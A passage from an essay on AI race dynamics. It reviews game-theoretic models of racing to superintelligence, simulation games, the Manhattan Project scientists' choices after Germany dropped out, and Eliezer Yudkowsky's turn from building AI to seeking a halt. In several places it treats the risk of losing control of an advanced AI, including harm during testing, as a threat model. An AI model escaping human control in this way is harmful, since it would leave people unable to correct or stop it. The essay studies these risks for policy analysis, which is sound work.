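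They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 to each state if both cooperate and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it must get 2 and the other 0 for the game to be a trust dilemma, although their table, read the usual way, gives the 2 to the state that cooperates. With those payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that the other will too. This is why they believe inspections to verify an agreement could be far from perfect and still work.

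Another of their examples favours building. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad. They say that a state concerned with its own survival would go ahead, because the risk from building is smaller. It would do so even though it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that China would hold back if it stopped. It would need to be more than 90 per cent confident of that before stopping. For the required confidence to fall to 11 per cent, the chance of losing control would have to be 89 per cent.

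One could reply that the example leaves out war and the threat to democracy, which would raise the risk of building. This is fair, but it means that weak inspections work only if states already believe that building is extremely dangerous. A government that believes the risk is 10 per cent will want much better evidence that its rival has stopped.

The assumption that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster also sets v at zero, so a state that expects its rival to race gets nothing by holding back and something by racing, however small its chances. Under Katzke and Futerman's own assumptions, then, a state never has reason to stop alone. A race is self-defeating in that both states would be better off without one, but this does not stop two states that distrust each other from racing. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore supports seeking an agreement better than it supports unilateral restraint.

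*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about agreements between rivals who fear disaster. It models a race to AGI in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage and everyone suffers if the technology fails. The players deploy early however large the catastrophe is, although most people would expect a large enough one to make them wait. The illustrative model gives a similar result when one player's entry adds no danger, because a disaster that will strike both sides anyway gives neither a reason to let the other win. Katzke and Futerman avoid this result by assuming that the danger largely disappears if both states hold back, and that each can trust the other to do so.

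On trust, Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to prove compliance also tend to expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be an easier case than most weapons, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres, which outsiders can see, and would look different from most civilian AI. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a project harder to find. Companies also use very large data centres to train models for ordinary customers, so inspectors who found one would still have to work out what it was for.

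### How the fear of losing adds to the danger

The illustrative model treats the chance of disaster as a fact about the technology, but in practice it also depends on the precautions developers take. Their fears about rivals affect how many precautions they can take without falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a competition between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

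A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so high enmity corresponds to a low v in the illustrative model. Skill matters most when μ is high, but when μ is low, a team can overtake more skilled rivals by taking fewer safety precautions.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Beating a rival instead of losing to one is worth the safety level multiplied by enmity. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only added risk. The gain and loss balance when safety equals μ divided by the product of enmity and n. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race has an even chance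 of ending in disaster. If μ is 2 instead, skill matters enough that both teams take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability and when they know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
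| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

More surprisingly, teams' knowledge of each other's capability can also do harm. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner can be reckless only if all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader takes risks if the team behind it is close. In the model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to complete safety.

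Enmity between teams is the factor that matters most for the two fears. If teams did not care who won, none would gain by cutting corners on safety. The more they fear a rival's victory, the more risk they accept to prevent it, and the more likely a disaster becomes. The fear of not building therefore creates some of the danger that makes people afraid to build. A developer who treats the two fears as independent will underestimate the danger, because rivals who are just as afraid of losing will also be less careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by sharing discoveries or merging projects, and a merger would also reduce the number of teams. Their model does not cover a team so hostile that it would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

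### What rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck in research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of that set-up for a race between two states but lets the weaker state win sometimes, with a frequency that depends on a quantity called decisiveness. If a state's performance (its capability minus its safety) is 0.1 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is 52 per cent at a decisiveness of 1, about 65 per cent at 6, and more than 99 per cent at 50.

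More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win them. Emery-Xu and colleagues link decisiveness to how well researchers understand the path to the technology. Early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, a state gains little by taking risks. Once the path is clear, extra effort improves a state's chances more. If they are right, developers have the strongest reason to neglect safety late in a race, when a dangerous system may be close.

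Once luck plays a role, the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowledge adds to the danger holds only in part. Two states compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut corners if they learn that they are close. In one example, with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness was above 6. Below that, the drop in competition outweighed the corner-cutting. States that knew nobody's capability, not even their own, were never in more danger than states that knew only their own.

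Emery-Xu and colleagues then change their model so that the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Each state's own precautions now do less to prevent one, so each state takes fewer. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to the danger, each chooses only 55 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered (unless it would already have taken full precautions in that case). The same risk exists in AI, where a company can lose control of a system during the race even if it doesn't win.

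Four historical cases illustrate the model. In October 1957 the Soviet Union showed publicly that it was slightly ahead by launching the satellite Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. Most states that know they are far behind in nuclear weapons have accepted the treaty against their spread, although North Korea has not. The fourth case is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

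The four cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence because they were chosen to illustrate it. The missile example is the least convincing. Emery-Xu and colleagues say they study races to invent a dangerous technology, not races to stockpile existing weapons, but most of the American build-up was stockpiling. The example still shows how large a response an imaginary lead can provoke.

A state that is behind also faces different choices from one that is ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a leader and a laggard who must decide whether to use a technology before anyone knows how to make it safe. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up. The leader would then have less to fear from slowing down than the two-player model suggests, as long as it kept its lead.

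### How people behave when they play the race

Players in a mathematical model do whatever gives them the highest payoff, but real people may be more or less cautious. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about developing advanced AI. Three of the researchers ran the sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies, usually from the United States and China. Each turn covers two years. Teams choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep either secret. A team that develops the most powerful kind of AI in the game must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

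In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team about to deploy such AI the chance to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Many of the players knew about the danger. In at least 25 of the games, more than half of the participants worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Teams playing companies often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, but neglected it in their own research until the end.

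Several teams often reached the final stage in the same turn. Each rolled separately for safety, and the story ended badly if any of them failed. Every extra team that deployed therefore added to the danger, which is the condition for unilateral restraint in the illustrative model, but the added danger may have been too small to make restraint the better choice. If each team had a 20 per cent chance of failing, one team deploying would be safe 80 per cent of the time and two would be safe 64 per cent of the time. With w and v at 0.5, the second team would still do better to deploy (0.48 against 0.40), so players who went ahead may have understood the danger correctly.

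Agreements to slow down were rare in the games, and teams commonly broke them. When an agreement existed, the facilitator secretly asked each side whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose to cheat. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, and this counts against Katzke and Futerman's hope that rational states would need little enforcement. The games support their fear of war much better. In quite a few, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing, which Katzke and Futerman cite as evidence for their argument.

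Players often avoided catastrophe when they paused before reaching AGI and used the time to check that their systems were safe, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that such caution may be less realistic. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes starting halfway through, but one such team could not guarantee a good ending because the others could still deploy their systems.

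Running the games also changed the three facilitators' minds. They became much more worried that a race could lead to war. They also grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states, because they considered such a victory far better than a global catastrophe. In the illustrative model, their v went up. None of them was building advanced AI, but their change of mind shows that repeated experience of how a race can end may change how people see the rival as well as the technology.

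The games are weak evidence about real governments and companies. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many actions and reported what they saw. They had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, so we can learn little about China from how they played Chinese officials. The game also has a last turn and conditions for victory, and players face no real consequences for ending the world, all of which makes gambling easier than it would be in life. Still, many players were already worried about AI, which should have made them more cautious than average, yet none of them delayed.

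### What the models leave out

The illustrative model leaves out the fear of losing AI's benefits. Its players reach advanced AI whether they race or build slowly, and they lose nothing from a year's delay. Adding such a loss can bring back the temptation to race. In the trust dilemma above, joint restraint is worth 0.7125 and racing alone is worth 0.60. If delay reduced the value of joint restraint by more than about 16 per cent, for example because people died waiting for cures, a player would again want to race against a rival who held back. An agreement between rivals could therefore fail even if both had kept to it, because one or both came to think that the delay itself did too much harm.

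The games also assume that the players know the risks and agree about them, which real developers do not. The estimates in Karnofsky's survey were so far apart that two respondents could have used the same model and reached opposite conclusions. Rivals may disagree in the same way and so think they are playing different games. One who sees a trust dilemma may hold back while the other sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. This is a particular problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument, which needs both governments to recognise the danger.

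A company or a government is also made up of people with different aims. A founder may want to be first, an investor may want a return, and a researcher may care mostly about safety. Each has a different v and a different view of the danger, and the organisation's choice depends on who has the power to make it. A researcher who concludes that the company should hold back may be able to change only their own part in the race, and any danger that part adds is much smaller than what the company adds.

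Developers also make these choices more than once, and between decisions they can learn about the technology or the rival. None of the models lets players discover partway through that a system is more dangerous than they thought, or that the rival they feared was never close. If the rival turns out not to exist, building slowly is worth 1 − c in the illustrative model and racing is worth 1 − e, so racing is a mistake if haste adds any danger.

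## When the rival disappears: the atomic scientists, 1939–1950

People in a race may keep going even after they learn that they have no rival. The best historical test is the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to having one. If that fear alone had kept the scientists at work, many of them should have left, but only one, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, appears to have done so.

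### The fear of a German bomb

In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, helped persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. The *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (Einstein, 1939) warned that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". Einstein had only two pieces of evidence about Germany: it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments.

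Einstein asked for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, a secure supply of uranium ore, and money to speed up university research, but not for a crash programme. Roosevelt received the letter that October but did not approve serious funding until October 1941.

The fear peaked in mid-1942. In June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work and reasonably assumed that German scientists were as able as his own, but he was also arguing for faster work on a project he helped to run. At about the same time, German leaders decided against a crash programme, partly because they thought a bomb would come too late to affect the war.

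*Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws lessons for AI from the bomb, treats the whole race as a mistake. It argues that the scientists' main achievement was to bring nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by a decade, because the United States would hardly have spent so much on them in peacetime. The decade is a guess about what would have happened without the race. "Mistake" is also too simple for the early years, since the United States and Germany were in similar positions until 1942 and nobody in Chicago could know what Germany had decided. Still, Einstein later called the letter the greatest mistake of his life, according to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997).

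Some of the scientists feared the bomb while they were working on it. When the first chain reaction succeeded in Chicago in December 1942, Szilard told his colleague Enrico Fermi that it would go down as a black day in human history. For people like him, the news that Germany had no bomb would remove the main reason for building one but leave the reasons against it.

### Who knew, and when

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme was making no progress. British agents could follow its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, more easily than they would have expected if he were working on a secret crash project, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not rely on that conclusion while there was any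 definite possibility that it was wrong.

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November, investigators from Alsos, an Allied mission that searched captured territory for German nuclear research, examined papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). Groves still seems to have had doubts until the Allies seized Germany's materials and scientists in the spring of 1945.

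Groves could not rule out a German bomb project just because no one had found one. But anyone who demands proof that a rival has stopped will keep racing long after the rival has probably stopped. Musk's advice to overestimate competitors has the same effect. The doubt also suited Groves, since the threat of a German bomb could justify almost anything the project did.

Most of the scientists knew less than Groves did. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* that Chicago's scientists had lived in "constant apprehension" about German work until the last day of the war in Europe, almost six months after Strasbourg. They could not act on a rival's disappearance they didn't know about, and Groves, who controlled the information, wanted them to keep working.

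### Why Rotblat left

Rotblat had better information than most because he was close to James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists on the project. He had also worried about the bomb since 1939, when he first saw that it was possible and tried to put it out of his mind. That August he asked his former professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on it, as he recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* (1989). Wertenstein left the decision to him but said he would not do such work himself. Germany's conquest of Poland a few weeks later overcame Rotblat's doubts. He convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one, and he never meant them to drop it, even on Germany.

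Rotblat went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, early in 1944. *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) describes what changed his mind there. Over dinner at Chadwick's house in March, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies who were losing thousands of soldiers a day. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. Rotblat also saw how much money and labour the Americans needed, and reasoned that if they were taking so long, the Germans would not be first. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

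Groves and Bohr gave Rotblat new reasons to fear building the bomb as his fear of not building it shrank. But it was the news about Germany that decided him. He said so again in emails near the end of his life, according to The New York Review of Books.

Rotblat's accounts differ in some details. In the 1989 interview he insisted that Chadwick had given him the news in October 1944, but in the New York Review's version it came from evidence the Allies found at Strasbourg in November. His memory for dates was imperfect. He recalled reaching Los Alamos in January 1944, but OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, from a US government history of the project, dates his landing in New York to mid-February. October is still possible, because British intelligence had reached the same conclusion long before. He also quoted Groves differently. In the interview, he said Groves had called subduing the Soviets one purpose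 of the bomb, rather than the real purpose, as he had quoted him elsewhere.

Rotblat did not tell the story publicly until 1985, and the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, thinks the usual version is too simple. Rotblat also had a personal reason to go, because he had left his wife in Poland and did not know what had happened to her. He and Chadwick agreed to give this as his official reason, and he later admitted that it was partly true.

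When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the head of security there accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb, and produced a thick file as evidence. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented meetings on dates when he was elsewhere. The security chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat was the only one who had left because the work had lost its purpose, and his colleagues never heard that argument from him.

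### Why his colleagues stayed

Rotblat pieced together his colleagues' reasons for staying on the project from conversations before he gave notice and long after the war. He found that scientific curiosity was the most common. People wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and they thought any debate about using the bomb should wait until they had tested it. Others were prepared to wait until the war with Japan was over, because they believed the bomb would save many American lives. Some agreed the project should have stopped but were afraid of harming their careers. He thought these people, who had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

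Only the argument about Japan replaced the German danger with a similar reason to continue, that holding back would cost lives. Curiosity and ambition do not depend on a rival. Fear of Germany may have brought the scientists to Los Alamos, but by 1944 many of them had other reasons to stay. They had spent a year or more on the most exciting problem of their careers, alongside some of the best physicists in the world.

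This is one man's account, and he had a reason to contrast himself with those who stayed. But he was not self-righteous, and 40 years later he wrote that he could not guarantee he would not build a bomb again in a similar situation. His objection had never been absolute. He had left because Germany was no longer a threat, and he might have returned to the work if a new Hitler had appeared.

### Opposing the bomb's use

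Most of the scientists who protested in 1945 stayed on the project and tried to influence what the government did with the bomb. On 2 June Compton briefed his Chicago staff on the work of the Interim Committee, which advised President Harry Truman on atomic policy. The briefing led to a flurry of activity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Nine days later a committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished its report. Its members included Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report.

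Franck and colleagues argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics. Other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the report. They warned that if the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would find it hard to trust American proposals for international control. They therefore wanted the bomb demonstrated to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. Franck and colleagues thought all the great powers wanted an agreement and lacked only trust in one another, which is the problem in a trust dilemma. They did not think trust would be enough, so they proposed that inspectors ration uranium ore or track every pound mined.

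They also addressed readers who did not believe in international control. If an arms race was inevitable, they argued, the United States should delay it by keeping the bomb secret and use the time to extend its lead. In five or six years it could have a substantial stockpile. The same reasoning had started the project, but the rival was now Russia instead of Germany.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The Interim Committee met on 21 June and reaffirmed that it saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb. Officials censored parts of the report before the government released it in 1946, as Wellerstein (2012) discusses in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*.

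In July Szilard circulated a petition to Truman that relied more on moral argument. He asked the president to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding, and not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Seventy people signed, most of them in Chicago, from senior physicists such as Eugene Wigner to junior chemists and research assistants. Szilard and J. J. Nickson, a doctor, were the only members of Franck's committee who signed. The petition never reached Truman. Groves looked for evidence to charge Szilard under the Espionage Act but found none.

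Franck and his colleagues did not ask the government to stop building bombs, and neither did Szilard. Franck's group allowed for using one against Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved. Szilard's petition allowed for its use if Japan refused the published terms. They all wanted to prevent an unannounced attack and the arms race that might follow. Since a government can own a bomb without dropping it, scientists who feared its use could oppose an attack on Japan without regretting their work.

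For the same reason, their protest is weaker evidence of a change of heart than it appears. Szilard had wanted a bomb in 1939 to protect against a German one, but in 1945 the government was preparing to use it on Japan, which had none. He could have objected to that without changing his mind about anything, because the project's purpose had changed.

### Chicago and Los Alamos

Everyone knew Germany had surrendered by the time Szilard wrote his petition, so the surrender cannot explain why people signed it in Chicago and not at Los Alamos. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that Chicago's scientists had more time and distance for second thoughts. Their main task had been to prove that a chain reaction was possible and to work out how to produce plutonium, and once they had done so, most of the work moved elsewhere. Los Alamos tested the first bomb on 16 July, at the height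 of the petition campaign, so its scientists were busiest when their doubts would have mattered most. This explanation fits well with those of Rotblat's colleagues who wanted to see the test before they discussed anything else.

The two laboratories also had different leaders. Compton told his staff about the government's deliberations and appointed Franck's committee himself. When Szilard asked his friend Edward Teller to collect signatures at Los Alamos, Teller first consulted the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer said politicians in Washington were already considering the question and scientists would do better to stay out of it. Nobody at Los Alamos signed. Chicago also had Szilard, an unusually persistent organiser. Two laboratories are too few to tell how much each of these differences mattered, though none of them has much to do with what people believed about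 Germany.

Chicago was less united than its reputation suggests. Farrington Daniels, who had by then become the laboratory's director, surveyed 150 of its scientists that July:

| How the United States should use the bomb | Share |
|---|---|
| As a weapon, to bring about surrender with the fewest Allied casualties | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then full use if Japan did not surrender | 46% |
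| An experimental demonstration in the United States, with Japanese observers | 26% |
| A public demonstration only | 11% |
| No use in combat, and complete secrecy afterwards | 2% |

Even at the centre of the protest, 61 per cent were willing to use the bomb as a weapon, but most of them only after a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender.

### A new rival and a bigger bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The United States again had a rival, this time one with a working bomb. American leaders had to decide whether to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "super", which would use an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion.

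The General Advisory Committee (1949), the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met on 29 and 30 October to discuss the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the meeting, and none of the eight members present supported a crash programme. They thought an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They saw no limit to its explosive power except the difficulty of delivering it, and no use for it apart from war. They warned that nobody could explore the weapon without developing it, because only a full test could show whether a design worked. A government therefore could not find out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible before deciding whether to build one.

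In the same report, they asked the Commission to look into producing more material for atomic bombs and to step up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they had not turned against nuclear weapons.

The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that the United States should never produce it. They called it a possible "weapon of genocide" and thought the danger to humanity wholly outweighed any military advantage. They doubted that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade, and they thought that building an American one would not deter it from trying. If the Soviet Union did build one and attacked with it, they argued, retaliating with the large American stockpile of atomic bombs would be about as effective as using a hydrogen bomb. In the illustrative model's terms,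 they were arguing for a higher v, because losing this race would do the United States little harm.

The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, used stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their policy was more conditional. They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect another power's test even without inspectors. They were trying to turn a race into a trust dilemma with a workable way to detect cheating.

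Seaborg, who had served on Franck's committee in 1945, missed the meeting because he was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he deplored the prospect of a large effort on the hydrogen bomb but could not conclude that the country should refrain. Some other scientists preferred to reopen negotiations. That November, the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) printed a call from members at the Brookhaven laboratory for the United States to stop presenting its plan for international control as take-it-or-leave-it.

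Teller had worked on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos during the war and wanted the crash programme. He believed that the Soviet Union would build the weapon whatever the United States did, and that coming second would be disastrous. In March 1950 he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that scientists should find out what is possible and leave the public and its representatives to decide what to build. Lee DuBridge, one of the six who signed the majority opinion, later told the historian Martin Sherwin that Teller's design had looked less promising each time Teller reported on it.

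On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had told the Commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested one in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 and a full-scale one in 1955, so the six had been too hopeful about the decade. Soviet physicists had started work before Truman's announcement, which supports Teller's belief that they would try anyway. It doesn't show whether Soviet leaders would have accepted the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, which the United States never offered.

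Opponents of the crash programme kept working on nuclear weapons after Truman's decision in 1950. Fermi soon helped with the calculations at Los Alamos, and Hans Bethe, a physicist who had also opposed the programme, did so later. Scientists had likewise stayed in nuclear weapons work after their rival disappeared in 1944.

### How far the analogy with AI goes

The scientists' reasons changed while their work continued, and this is the part of their history that applies best to AI. They started because of Germany and went on because of curiosity, the war with Japan and then the Soviet Union. An AI company can just as easily find a new rival to justify its work. OpenAI was founded to keep Google from being first, and was soon also competing with Anthropic. Someone who says they are building AI only because of a particular rival should be able to say what they would do if that rival dropped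 out.

*Are you really in a race?* recommends making sure that a race exists before joining it, and being careful when anyone insists on secrecy. Groves's handling of the news from Germany supports both. The essay particularly warns that people will support a sprint to AGI because an opponent has more than a 10 per cent chance of getting there first. Yet a 10 per cent chance of a Nazi bomb was a good reason to act in 1942, and someone who thinks a rival's AGI would be as bad could make the same argument. The history of the atomic scientists better supports checking again, after a race has begun, that it still exists, and deciding in advance what evidence would be enough to stop it.

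Checking on a rival may be easier with AI, because companies release their models and competitors can see roughly how they compare. The Manhattan Project had to send investigators behind an advancing army to check on Germany. But a secret government AI programme would be as hard to rule out as Germany's was. It may also be harder to tell when a rival is out of the race, because no AI rival is likely to surrender on a known date. A rival may only fall behind, and it could catch up again.

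The analogy between the bomb and AI is weakest on the fear of building. A bomb does not act on its own. The atomic scientists feared what governments would do with it, so many of them could favour building it and oppose dropping it. That position offers less comfort to someone who fears losing control of AI, because a capable enough system could do harm during testing, before anyone had decided to use it. The nearest wartime equivalent was the worry that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which Heisenberg could not rule out. Physicists could settle that question by calculation, but nobody can yet calculate whether an AI system will stay under control.

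AI companies also differ from a wartime state. Groves could threaten a scientist with arrest for explaining why he was leaving, and all the scientists worked for one project with one customer. AI researchers can resign and publicly explain why, though they may have signed confidentiality agreements and may own valuable shares. Unlike the wartime government, their employers expect to make money from what they build, and would still expect to if their rivals disappeared.

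People would also still fear losing AI's benefits if their rivals disappeared. Franck and colleagues hoped that nuclear research would bring electric power and useful radioactive materials, but nobody had joined a wartime bomb project for fear of losing those. If every rival stopped tomorrow, Amodei would have more time, but his hope of curing diseases would still give him a reason to build advanced AI.

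## Coming to believe one's own project could fail: Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, set out as a teenager to create superintelligence but changed course after he came to believe that his own project could kill everyone. Unlike Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project because its rival had disappeared, Yudkowsky changed course while other people were still trying to build superintelligence. He and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded to build superintelligence, now want a worldwide halt to its development.

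### Beating nanotechnology

In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky announced a web page that offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*). By the Singularity he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In a later memoir, *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalled that he thought everyone needed more intelligence, himself included, and knew at once that he would spend his life on this. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question for denial. It seemed obvious to him that a superintelligence would be more moral than people, because he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics and nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee.

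If he was right, it hardly mattered who built superintelligence, and the danger was building it too late. In *The Plan to Singularity*, posted on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted that nanotechnology, which he expected to let people build machines atom by atom, would lead rapidly to nuclear war or something worse. He guessed that at the current pace nanotechnology would arrive around 2010, AI around 2020, and the copying of human minds into computers around 2040. He projected that if nobody intervened, the world would be destroyed.

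Yudkowsky therefore thought AI had to arrive at least ten years early. He set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005, though he said neither was the most likely date. His proposed route was a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to do so again. He thought copying minds would take too long to speed up.

Yudkowsky's rival was a technology, not a company or country, and it threatened everyone. He wrote that people could not "afford to be picky" about what kind of Singularity they got. He defined failure as an event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so permanently prevented the Singularity. He thought billions of deaths would probably count as a partial failure, but he was thinking of deaths in war. A superintelligence that wiped out humanity and survived would not clearly have met his definition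 of failure.

Yudkowsky wanted his supporters to oppose any attempt to regulate AI and to be ready to evade the rules if they lost. He thought the project might have to move to Australia or China, or go underground, with anonymous programmers submitting encrypted code. In 2023 he asked governments for the kind of ban he had once planned to evade.

### Adding safety without slowing down

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the purpose the Institute gave on its tax forms: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI with benevolent goals. When the Institute received tax-exempt status in 2001, Yudkowsky said in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt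 status* that its long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly.

The founders therefore knew from the start that an AI might not be benevolent. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky asked whether a future AI would be helpful or hostile and described how to design one with benevolent goals. But he still expected a superintelligence to work out for itself what was right. He later described friendly design as a contingency plan in case there was no such thing as right for it to discover. He could add this contingency without admitting that his original plan had been wrong.

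It didn't slow him down either. In July 2001 the Institute launched a new programming language, Flare, to help build the AI. In a note to his plan, which he last revised that April, Yudkowsky wrote that he had compressed its technical stages into three and might need fewer resources than he had thought.

### The change of 2002

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates his change of mind to late 2002. Until then he had pictured AI as an improved human mind. He came to see that a system could be extremely good at achieving goals without having anything people would recognise as morality. He got the idea from trying to write a science fiction story about a process that could bring about chosen outcomes without being a mind. Looking back at his 1997 proposals, he concluded that they would have killed everyone if they had worked.

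Yudkowsky had admitted for two years that an AI might turn out badly, but he had not felt that it could happen to him. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents kill people and still doesn't wear a seat belt. In 2002 he realised that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He now thought that his careful arguments for going ahead without complete knowledge had been persuasive only because of his ignorance, since someone who doesn't understand how a system works cannot estimate the danger of not understanding it. His new rule was to stop until he knew that the next step was safe.

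He also realised that having the best project available would not save him, since he was "not being graded on a curve". The argument for building first rests on a comparison between builders, but even the best builder can cause a disaster.

Yudkowsky attributed the delay between admitting the problem and acting on it mainly to the attitudes of people in his field, who respected those who had written code or at least claimed to be ready to write it. Someone who said "I'm not ready" lost status. He thought this had held him back more than any reluctance to postpone the Singularity, partly because he shared the attitude himself.

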